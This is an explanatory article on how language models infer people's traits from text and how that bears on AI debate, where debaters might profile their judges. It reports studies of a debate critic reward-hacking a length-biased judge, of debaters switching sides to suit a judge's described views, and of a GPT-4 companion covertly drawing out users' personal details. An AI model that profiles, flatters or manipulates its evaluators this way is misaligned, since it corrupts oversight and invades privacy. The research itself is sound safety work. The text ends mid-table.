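# How language models infer politics, religion and moral outlook from text, and what this means for AI debate judges

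## AI debate and the reading of traits from text

In AI debate, two AI systems, called debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which of them is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and the debaters earn their reward by winning. Researchers developed AI debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking their work.

A separate line of research studies attribute inference, which means guessing a writer's traits, such as age, party or religion, from text that may not state them. Language models do this well for some traits and badly for others. Attribute inference is relevant to debate because a judge who questions a debater also gives it a sample of writing. But researchers have measured attribute inference mostly on social media posts and chat logs, so any claim about what a debater could learn about its judge extrapolates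 from those settings.

### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The paper's running example is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska side has no reply, Bali wins, and the judge has learned something that was in neither initial answer.

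The proposal assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent against an equally able opponent, who needs to find only one flaw. If the assumption is right, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and a judge can reach correct answers that they could not have reached alone, however long they thought. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks (polynomial time) who hears two perfect debaters can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether anything similar holds for human judges.

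Debate experiments with human judges have had fairly good results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used AI debaters on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

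In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model through RLAIF (reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward). One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, and a second copy, the critic, attacked the solution. A weaker judge model then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so a side with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and the other received 0.25. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to win the judge's votes without being right. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored longer arguments. The critic learned to exploit this preference from training on the votes, without being told about it.

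### Questions with no checkable answer

Some disputes are about questions of fact. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. Debaters can cite published studies on that claim, and judges of any political outlook can follow the citations. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups.

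Suppose two debaters argue over whether a doctor should be allowed to help a terminally ill patient who asks to die. They could agree on every medical and legal fact and still disagree about how much relieving suffering should count against protecting life. No quotation can settle that, so the judge has to decide how to weigh the two, and a debater that knew the judge's weighting would know which argument to put first. Nobody can mark the verdict wrong afterwards, so if a debater won by flattering the judge's outlook, the experimenters would have no error to count.

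Irving and colleagues conceded that it is easy to be sceptical about debate on complex moral questions, and wondered whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were already wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate could help a biased judge who is willing to be corrected, but could amplify the bias of a judge who gladly accepts whatever reinforces it. This matters in practice because Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate. Bias can also affect judgments on factual questions, since evaluators are unlikely to start with no prior belief about the answer, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

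Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Before some debates, they gave a model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own view, and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched without a description. This is good evidence that a debater will use what it knows about a judge's outlook. It doesn't show whether a debater could infer that outlook, because the researchers supplied it.

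### What a debater can see of its judge

How much debaters can learn about the judge depends on the debate's rules. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people read finished transcripts, and the researchers recorded their prior beliefs without passing them to the debaters, who therefore saw nothing of the judge. Michael and colleagues let debaters see much more. Their judges gave some initial thoughts and then, on each turn, could write up to 750 characters of questions, interpretations and demands. They also entered their current probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. A debater's final score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so the displayed probability was in effect a running score. The judge's name stayed hidden until everyone had filled in a feedback form.

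A debater may have the judge's written questions, which show what the judge thinks important, as well as the judge's vocabulary, spelling and tone. It may also see the judge's reactions between rounds, such as a move from 50% to 70% confidence, and past verdicts if the same judge sits repeatedly. Irving and colleagues allowed for debaters that draw on earlier debates, and argued that this would not change optimal play in a zero-sum game. Their argument is about ideal players, however, and a debater that starts out knowing nothing about its judge might still learn a good deal from past verdicts.

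Hiding the judge completely can hurt an honest debater. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal trial in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, and the honest one lost. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. For the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. Such questions help an honest debater clear up confusion, but they also let any debater learn about the judge.

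Suppose that the judge in the debate on assisted dying writes, "Who protects a patient whose family wants it over with?" A debater might draw three quite different conclusions from this:

- The judge is religious, or elderly, or conservative. This would be a lasting trait, which the judge carries from one debate to the next and could report in a survey.
- The judge leans against allowing doctors to help. This would be a view on the question at hand, and the judge might hold it for reasons unconnected with religion or politics, such as years of work with disabled patients.
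- The last speech left the judge worried about pressure from relatives. This would be a passing reaction, and a good reply might remove it within a minute.

Almost all research on attribute inference concerns lasting traits. These are plausibly the least useful thing for a debater to know when trying to win a single debate, because a trait only loosely predicts a judge's view, and a judge who types "70%" has already stated that view. Traits would matter more early in the debate, before the judge has reacted to anything, or under rules that hide the judge's leanings but let debaters read what the judge writes.

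### Author profiling before language models

Programs could guess traits from text long before they could hold a conversation. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2003), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, on 566 British texts that averaged about 34,000 words. It ignored subject matter and counted function words ("for", "with", "the") and short sequences of parts of speech. It identified the author's sex about 80% of the time. Women in the sample used more pronouns, and men used more determiners, such as "a" and "the". However, a classifier trained only on fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction, and vice versa. The patterns may not hold for a debate judge's two-line question either, since it is very different from both kinds of text.

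Much of the later work centred on PAN, a yearly series of contests in which research teams tested their programs on the same labelled texts, many of them tweets. Early rounds covered age, gender and personality, and the 2017 round added varieties of a language. *Including Dialects and Language Varieties in Author Profiling* (2017) describes one entry from that round, which averaged 75% on gender across four languages and reached 97% on varieties of Portuguese. Other researchers used data other than prose. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the pages that people had "liked" on Facebook, and its model correctly discriminated between Democrats and Republicans in 85% of cases. That task leaves out everyone who belongs to neither party, and the model relies on a record of preferences that a debater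 would not ordinarily have.

All of these systems needed a training set for each trait. Language models don't, because they can work zero-shot, from an instruction alone and without labelled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, which mainly studied Reddit profiles, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on data from the 2018 PAN contest. GPT-4 beat every earlier approach by a wide margin. Anyone can now ask a model about any trait, including a writer's religion or moral outlook, without first collecting thousands of examples. Checking the answers still takes labelled data, so there is less evidence on how well models infer traits that are less commonly recorded.

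### How researchers score a guess

Researchers score a guess about a writer's trait against a record called the ground truth, which is ideally the writer's own answer to a survey. Sometimes the record is only the opinion of another person who has read the same text. A high score then shows agreement with that reader and may show little about the writer.

Accuracy, the share of guesses that match the ground truth, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 70 of 100 judges are secular and 30 are religious, a program that labels every judge secular scores 70% without using anything they wrote. The score from always guessing the most common value is called the majority baseline. An accuracy of 72% would be close to worthless for these judges, but it would be a real result if they were evenly split, because the baseline would then be 50%. *A Comparative Analysis of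 Distributional Term Representations for Author Profiling* (2019) reuses texts from the 2014 PAN contest, which have equal numbers of men and women but very uneven age groups, with only 6 of the 147 blog profiles in the 18–24 band.

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that looks at one value of the trait at a time. Say a model reads the 100 judges' questions and labels 20 of the judges religious, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its positive guesses that are right, is 15/20, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true cases it finds, is 15/30, or 0.5. F1 combines the two:

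F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6

The model's accuracy is 80%, because it also gets 65 of the secular judges right. The program that always predicts "secular" finds no religious judges, so its F1 is 0 for "religious" but about 0.82 for "secular". An F1 figure therefore means little unless you know which value it refers to. Many researchers average the F1 scores over all the values, which would give this program 0.41.

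Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of guesses that are right. About 80% of the guesses that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are correct. People are often poorly calibrated. The judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were overconfident, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. Rahman and colleagues summarised the mismatch with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time, and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse. Even well-calibrated guesses may not be useful. A program that guessed "secular, 70% sure" for each of the 100 imaginary judges would be perfectly calibrated, but its guesses would not help a debater learn anything about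 the particular judge it faced.

### Moral foundations

Moral outlook lacks the familiar labels that religion and party have, so many researchers borrow labels from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds. Care is concern for those who suffer and anger at cruelty. Fairness covers equal treatment, rights and the punishment of cheats. Loyalty is the duty people feel towards their own family, group or country. Authority is respect for legitimate leaders, rules and traditions. Sanctity is the sense that some things, often including human life and the body, are sacred and that people must not degrade them.

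Most people recognise all five moral foundations but weigh them differently. Graham and colleagues, cited in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that people's political views differ because of these weights. In the debate on assisted dying, a judge who gives most weight to care and one who gives most weight to sanctity might accept the same facts but vote for opposite sides. Two judges who care most about suffering might also disagree, if one is thinking of the patient's pain and the other of the pressure on patients who would rather live.

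## How a model turns wording into a guess about its author

### Four kinds of cue

A cue is any feature of a text that makes one value of a trait more likely than another. Some cues name the trait outright and others only shift the odds a little. Most cues fall into four groups: disclosure, local or specialist knowledge, vocabulary and topic, and register.

Disclosure means that the writer states the trait. If a judge in the debate on assisted dying writes, "As a Catholic, I find this hard", the debater can read the trait directly from the sentence. A model still has to work out whose trait it is. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote test messages in which a user calls herself poor and her neighbour rich. A program that only searched for the word "rich" would misclassify her. People also disclose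 traits in passing, for instance by writing "as a father" while asking about something else.

A model can use local or specialist knowledge in a text to infer traits the writer never states. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment complaining about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no place, but the hook turn is used particularly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 guessed that city. A judge who asked about "double effect" without explaining it would give a similar clue. Double effect is the doctrine that a doctor may relieve pain in a way that also shortens life, if death is not the aim, and most people who know the term have studied medicine, philosophy or theology. Deleting stated personal details does not remove such clues. When Staab and colleagues ran texts through software that strips out personal information, models could still infer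 many traits, including location and age, partly from regional slang the software left in.

Vocabulary and topic are usually weaker evidence. A judge who writes "assisted suicide" is probably somewhat more likely to oppose the practice than one who writes "aid in dying", but many people use whichever term they heard last. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used miso soup, beer and trips to the mall as cues because stereotypes link them with Asian people, men and teenagers, respectively. A topic can suggest a demographic trait, but not reliably, since many women also drink beer.

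Register is the level and style of language a writer adopts for an occasion, including dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) isolates dialect by translating requests from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English without changing what they ask. It also tests first names, earlier conversations and explicit labels. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found that dialect and explicit labels had the strongest effects on models' answers. Dialect may be less useful to a debater than this suggests, because people change register to suit the setting. Someone who texts friends in dialect may well write formally to a debater.

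### Why next-word prediction rewards a guess

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of documents. Nobody tells it who wrote them, but Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that the task pushes a model to infer properties of the author. His example is a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas, a kind of turnip, are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so general knowledge about rutabagas does little to predict the rest of the sentence. A good prediction depends on what else a person with that belief would probably say.

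The reasoning can be put as an equation, in which the sum runs over all the kinds of author who might have written the text:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

The first term on the right is a guess about the author. A model that gets this term wrong will assign too much probability to words the author would not use, and training penalises it for that. The network does not need a separate component for each term, but its predictions have to be similar to those the equation gives.

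Andreas tested the idea with an invented encyclopedia that has three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without author labels. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Halfway through an article, the probe identified the type of author 98% of the time. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type.

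Andreas designed this world so that the author's type decided almost everything in an article. He also cites an experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network never saw the star ratings, but a single unit inside it came to separate positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. Whether a reviewer liked the product affects much of the review's wording, so tracking it greatly improved the network's predictions. Tracking a trait improves next-word prediction only to the extent that the trait changes what comes next, and other traits affect far fewer words. A writer's religion, for example, may change almost nothing in a text about car repairs.

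Chatbots then go through further training, in which people or other models rate their answers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, argue that this also encourages guesses about the reader, since an answer that suits the reader gets a better rating. They add that an accurate picture of the rater can help a model get ratings it doesn't deserve. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* makes the related point that keeping up a sophisticated deception takes a good model of the listener and of what the listener will believe. A debater's reward depends on a judge's verdict, so debate training would plausibly encourage guesses about the judge, though none of these works tested debaters.

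### Combining the cues

Probability theory has a rule for how far each cue should move a guess. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. Even odds, or 1 to 1, correspond to 50%. The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the cue if the writer has the trait, divided by the probability of seeing it if the writer does not. If 10% of religious judges and 5% of secular judges would ask a certain question, that question has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "religious". The update rule is then:

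posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of cue 1 × likelihood ratio of cue 2 × …

Take a judge in the debate on assisted dying who might be religious or secular, and start from even odds. The judge uses the word "conscience", asks whether doctors could refuse to take part, and writes in a formal register. Suppose that these cues have likelihood ratios of 1.5, 2 and 1.2. (The numbers are invented.)

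posterior odds = 1 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 are a probability of 3.6/4.6, or 78%. No single cue would have justified much confidence, since even the strongest, the question about refusal, would have raised the probability only from 50% to 67%.

However, the multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent among religious judges and also among secular ones. In this example they probably aren't, because anyone who asks whether doctors may refuse is likely to use the word "conscience", whatever their religion. If the word adds nothing once the question is known, its ratio should be 1 instead of 1.5, and the odds fall to 2.4 to 1, or 71%. Longer texts make the error worse, because a debater can become more confident as the judge writes more without becoming more likely to be right. Suppose a judge expresses the same worry in five ways and the debater counts each one as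 a new cue with a ratio of 2. The debater arrives at odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, when the judge has given only one piece of evidence, which supports odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

The starting odds matter too, especially when the cues are weak. If only 30 in 100 judges are religious, the prior odds are 3 to 7. A formal register, with its ratio of 1.2, raises the probability from 30% to 34%, so the best guess is still "secular". All three cues together, treated as independent, raise it to 61% instead of 78%. To infer a trait that few judges share, a debater would need a very strong cue or many separate ones.

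The rule is a standard for judging guesses, and a network may not multiply anything like this internally. But a model does need some substitute for the ratios and the prior, and it seems to get both from its training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied OLMo, a model whose training text is public. For various occupations, they compared how often the text showed women in that occupation with how strongly the model's activations marked a user in it as female. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model had in effect learned its ratios from written descriptions of people, which can differ from the people who actually judge debates.

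Models also have default guesses about users, which act like a prior. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged three open models' internal representations of users over thousands of texts, including real chats. The models had seven or eight billion parameters. The average user came out as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although the models' confidence in these guesses was low. Other methods of eliciting defaults give different results. Choi and colleagues asked versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, to write a story about the user, and the main character was almost always female. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that two models drifted towards treating the user as a child when the conversation contained no clue to age. A debater with defaults like these would start from the wrong odds for most panels of judges,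 and weak cues would do little to correct them.

### Guesses that nobody asked for

A model that guesses a writer's traits well when asked might not guess them otherwise, so researchers have trained probes on activations from ordinary conversations. In the best-known attempt, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given age, gender, education level or economic status. They then fed the conversations to Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained probes to identify the trait from its activations. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

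Chen and colleagues got those figures from probes applied after adding a prompt about the user, so they don't quite show what the model guesses unprompted. A second set of probes, applied at the end of the user's own message without the extra prompt, scored 91% to 96%. Chen and colleagues used this second set for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations so that it responds as if to a different sort of user.

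*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) reanalysed the same conversations and showed that these scores are much less informative than they look. Garg trained a simple classifier using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without Llama's activations or any other language model, and it did about as well as the probes.

| Trait | Majority baseline | Wording alone (Garg) | Probe after a prompt about the user (Chen and colleagues) | Probe on the user's message (Chen and colleagues) |
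|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Economic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The activations carry information about the words the model has just read, so a probe can succeed by detecting those words, even if the model has inferred nothing about the person. Here the words were enough to identify the trait, because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations to display it. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's habits in playing, say, an old man, rather than signs of the trait itself. Garg concludes that the probes neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of its user.

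A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. Garg's reanalysis includes an example from research on whether models represent truth. Probes trained on statements about the sizes of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained only on the wording of the same statements did no better than chance. In that case, the activations contained information that the wording did not.

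Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a test of this sort on user traits. They trained probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, then applied the probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation. A probe can't learn to connect nursing with women from sentences like "I'm a woman", so any such connection has to come from the language model. In the model Magistral, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names almost perfectly. In Qwen, the gender readings for occupations closely followed the share of women in each job in the United States, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.70 across the three models for which the paper gives figures.

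This is fairly good evidence that a model can associate a user with a gender without being asked. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, where people seldom give only a name or a job. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit or stereotyped cue, and the probes scored an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on further messages of that type. The same probes scored 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, while probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7.

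In that experiment, Holmov and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and scored the probes against its answers, right or wrong. A high score therefore means that a probe matched the model's guesses, even if those guesses were incorrect. Choi and colleagues had real survey answers for their users, so they could compare their tool's output with both the model's guesses and the truth. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write an imaginary obituary or encyclopedia entry for the user and noted the gender it chose. The tool, which they had trained to interpret the model's activations, matched this choice 73% of the time but matched the user's actual gender only 61% of the time. Asking the model outright gave 56%. These figures are far below the 94% that Chen and colleagues obtained for gender on role-played chats, although the models and methods also differ.

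Steering experiments give some evidence that models use these internal guesses. Holmov and colleagues compressed the model's representation of the user into 128 numbers, edited them, and wrote them back into the network. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B from one value of a trait towards another, for example from male to female, its multiple-choice answers changed as intended 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since answers about other traits also changed 37% of the time. In one example outside the multiple-choice questions, lowering the user's apparent income led the model to recommend cheaper travel.

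### Answers that change with the user

Examining what models write avoids the difficulties of probing and is closer to what matters in a debate. Neplenbroek and colleagues used both methods. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a simulated user introduces themselves and then asks for six rounds of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or economic status. The things users mentioned were either neutral, like bread, or tied to a stereotype, like miso soup. They tested three open models, from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families.

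Even when the user had not stated their race, stereotyped topics strongly affected some models' activations. A probe on Gemma labelled the user Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models gave the stereotyped answer in at most 2% of replies for any group. But an indirect request could still bring out the stereotype. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, Llama was asked for a story about the user visiting a festival of their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

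When users stated one gender and then discussed topics associated with another, the probe on Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often than before. If debaters behave similarly, asking one what it has assumed about its judge would be a poor check, because the assumption might appear only in its choice of examples and arguments.

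Newer models show the same split between direct and indirect requests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation for a user. It recommended the male occupation 82.7% of the time when the user's stored preferences included sports associated with men, and 62.5% of the time when they included sports associated with women. Yet it declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. Part of the 20-point gap may not come from a guess about gender, because a liking for rugby might suggest a physical job directly. This distinction may not matter much to a debater, who can use a cue to choose the best argument without first assigning the judge to a group.

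Political leaning has received less attention than gender or race. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT with three imaginary users. One had typically Republican opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and another had typically Democratic opinions on the same subjects. Neither named a party. The third expressed no opinions. ChatGPT received the opinions either through custom instructions, which the user types into a settings page, or through its memory of earlier chats. The researchers then asked it eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

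Some of the answers were very different. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border barriers and stricter immigration enforcement to the Republican user with custom instructions, and electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic one. Asked how to improve the world, it recommended church programmes to the Republican user. Its answers about the effects of climate change were similar.

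The study was too small to show how much of this was due to politics. Most questions had only one answer per condition, and ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured the overlap between pairs of answers, dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. The Republican and Democratic answers in the memory condition overlapped by 24% on average. But the same Republican user's answers from memory and from custom instructions overlapped by only 23%. By this measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing how ChatGPT had received the same opinions. Word overlap is a crude measure, and it would miss a change of emphasis expressed in similar words. The evidence for a political shift therefore rests on a close reading of a few dozen answers. The cues were also obvious, because opposing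 abortion and putting gun rights first more or less reveals a user's party.

In a much larger experiment, Weeber and colleagues compared different ways of conveying the same trait. They put 1,666 questions to seven models and collected about 10.5 million answers. They varied the user's age, gender or race and conveyed it through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. The names and statements appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the operator's background instructions. The earlier conversations came either from real people or from a model playing a person. The questions covered medical, legal and political matters, salaries, personal conflicts, health claims and requests for political writing. For each of 24 combinations of task and trait, the researchers tested whether the answers differed between groups.

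Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24 combinations, conversations by real people in 9, and names in the system prompt in only 1. The result for names is surprising because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti obtained nearly perfect readings from first names. The models and tasks differed, but a likely explanation is that a model can hold information about a user that doesn't affect most of its answers.

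With so many answers, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so these counts don't show how large the effects were, and many were modest. Users who said they were in an older age group received salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher, and models told them to seek medical attention over ten percentage points more often. The conversations by real people are the closest match to a judge's written questions, but Weeber and colleagues used five per group and did not control their topics, so some of the differences may reflect what a particular chat was about. The models also had no incentive to treat users differently, whereas a debater rewarded by a judge would have a reason to act on weak cues that these chatbots ignored.

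The effects varied by task. Political questions produced significant differences in only 3 of 18 combinations of cue and trait. These users had revealed only their age, gender or race, whereas the users in the ChatGPT experiment had stated political opinions. The most sensitive task used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model's verdict on who was at fault differed between groups in 11 of 18 combinations, even though the story stayed the same.

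## Location, age, sex and identity from short samples

A chatbot that tailors its advice to a user may still be wrong about who the user is. In 2023, Staab and colleagues measured how often models correctly guess an unusually wide range of traits, and much later work builds on theirs.

### Eight traits from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues studied 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and looked for eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They did not look for political leaning or religion. They used only comments from 381 forums they thought likely to reveal the traits, including forums for particular cities, professions, new parents and divorced men. People there have good reason to mention where they live or whether they are married. A judge questioning a debater about assisted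 dying usually has no such reason, so the results probably overstate what a debater could learn about the judge from a similar amount of text.

Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded the traits they could infer and how sure they were of each. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases, while the models got only the comments and their dates. Staab and colleagues then scored nine models against the 1,066 labels that the readers had been at least "quite certain" of, so the scores measure agreement with a careful reader.

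GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models generally did better. Llama-2's accuracy rose from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion.

| Trait | Form of the answer | Labels | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Two options | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | Free text | 41 | 92.7% |
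| Relationship status | Four options | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | Free text | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | Number or range | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | Free text | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | Six options | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | Five options | 40 | 62.5% |

The 86.2% accuracy for location is arguably more impressive than the 97.8% for sex, because random guessing would get about half of the sexes right but almost none of the cities. When GPT-4 gave an exact age, it counted as right if it was within five years of the reader's figure. The income score is based on only 40 labels and could easily be ten points too high or too low. Some of the income errors were near misses, in which GPT-4 guessed "low income" for someone the reader had recorded as having no income.

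Other apparent errors may have been mistakes by the human readers. Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the data, and GPT-4's score rose to 92.7% on the 222 labels where the two readers agreed. They also checked whether the models had memorised the comments by giving them the first part of a comment and asking for the rest. The close matches were things like famous jokes and common web addresses.

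Most of the profiles contained fewer than about 4,000 characters. Michael and colleagues allowed judges 750 characters a turn, so a judge would need five or six full turns to write that much. A long debate could give a debater a sample of similar length, although much less of it would be about the judge's own life.

### Anonymized text and leading questions

If debate organisers removed personal details from judges' questions, a model might still be able to infer the judges' locations. Staab and colleagues set a commercial Microsoft anonymization tool to replace every place, organisation, date, age, sum of money and mention of a person with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the tool should have removed all place names.

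The readers had also rated how hard each trait was to work out, and these ratings show where the tool helped. The figures below cover the five traits in the anonymization test: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| What the reader needed | Original text | Anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing, because the writer stated the trait | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2. A simple inference | 78.2% | 59.2% |
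| 3. Some reasoning | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4. A web search | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5. A web search and considerable effort | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Anonymization lowered accuracy most where the writer had stated the trait outright, and less where a reader had to infer it from context. GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3, probably because level 4 often required only an obscure fact, such as which town sells a certain drink, and GPT-4 can recall many of these. The bottom row is weak evidence because it covers only 13 labels, and the drop from 69.2% to 61.5% is just one fewer correct guess.

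A model might also get people to reveal more about themselves. To avoid testing this on real people, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both parts. One copy posed as a friendly chat companion, with secret instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. The other played the user, with an invented life story and orders not to reveal those facts. In one conversation, the companion claimed to live in Toronto and asked about local winter customs, and the user, playing a programmer in Zurich, described fondue and mulled wine at the Christmas markets. Over 224 conversations, the companion's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

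A model playing a Swiss programmer may mention fondue more readily than a real one would, so these figures are only a rough guide. Debaters also have less freedom than a chat companion, since a story about winter in Toronto would look odd in a debate on assisted dying. But a debater could plausibly write, "Anyone who has nursed a dying parent will recognise this," and see whether the judge responds with a personal experience. Staab and colleagues told their chat companion to draw out personal information, so their experiment does not show whether a debater would learn to do so from being rewarded for favourable verdicts.

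Staab and colleagues also generated 525 much shorter exchanges, each with one question and one answer, and GPT-4 identified the hidden trait in 73.7% of them. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% on the easiest exchanges to 64.7% on the hardest. So a single reply can be enough to identify a trait if it contains a clue. The researchers had removed exchanges without clues, but many exchanges with a real judge would have none.

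### Tests against the writers' own records

Better evidence comes from data in which the label doesn't depend on someone reading the text. GPT-4's result on the 2018 PAN data is one example. Staab and colleagues gave it sets of 100 tweets from each of 1,900 Twitter users, half of them men and half women, and it identified the user's sex 90.2% of the time. The best program in the contest had reached 82.2% after training on 3,000 labelled users. (The comparison is slightly loose, because Staab and colleagues did not have the contest's own test set.)

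Researchers can also check a model's guesses against dating profiles, because users fill in their own details. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4, read an average of 300 words from each of 300 OkCupid profiles. The baseline in the table uses only how common each answer was in the sample.

| Trait | Baseline | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
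| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

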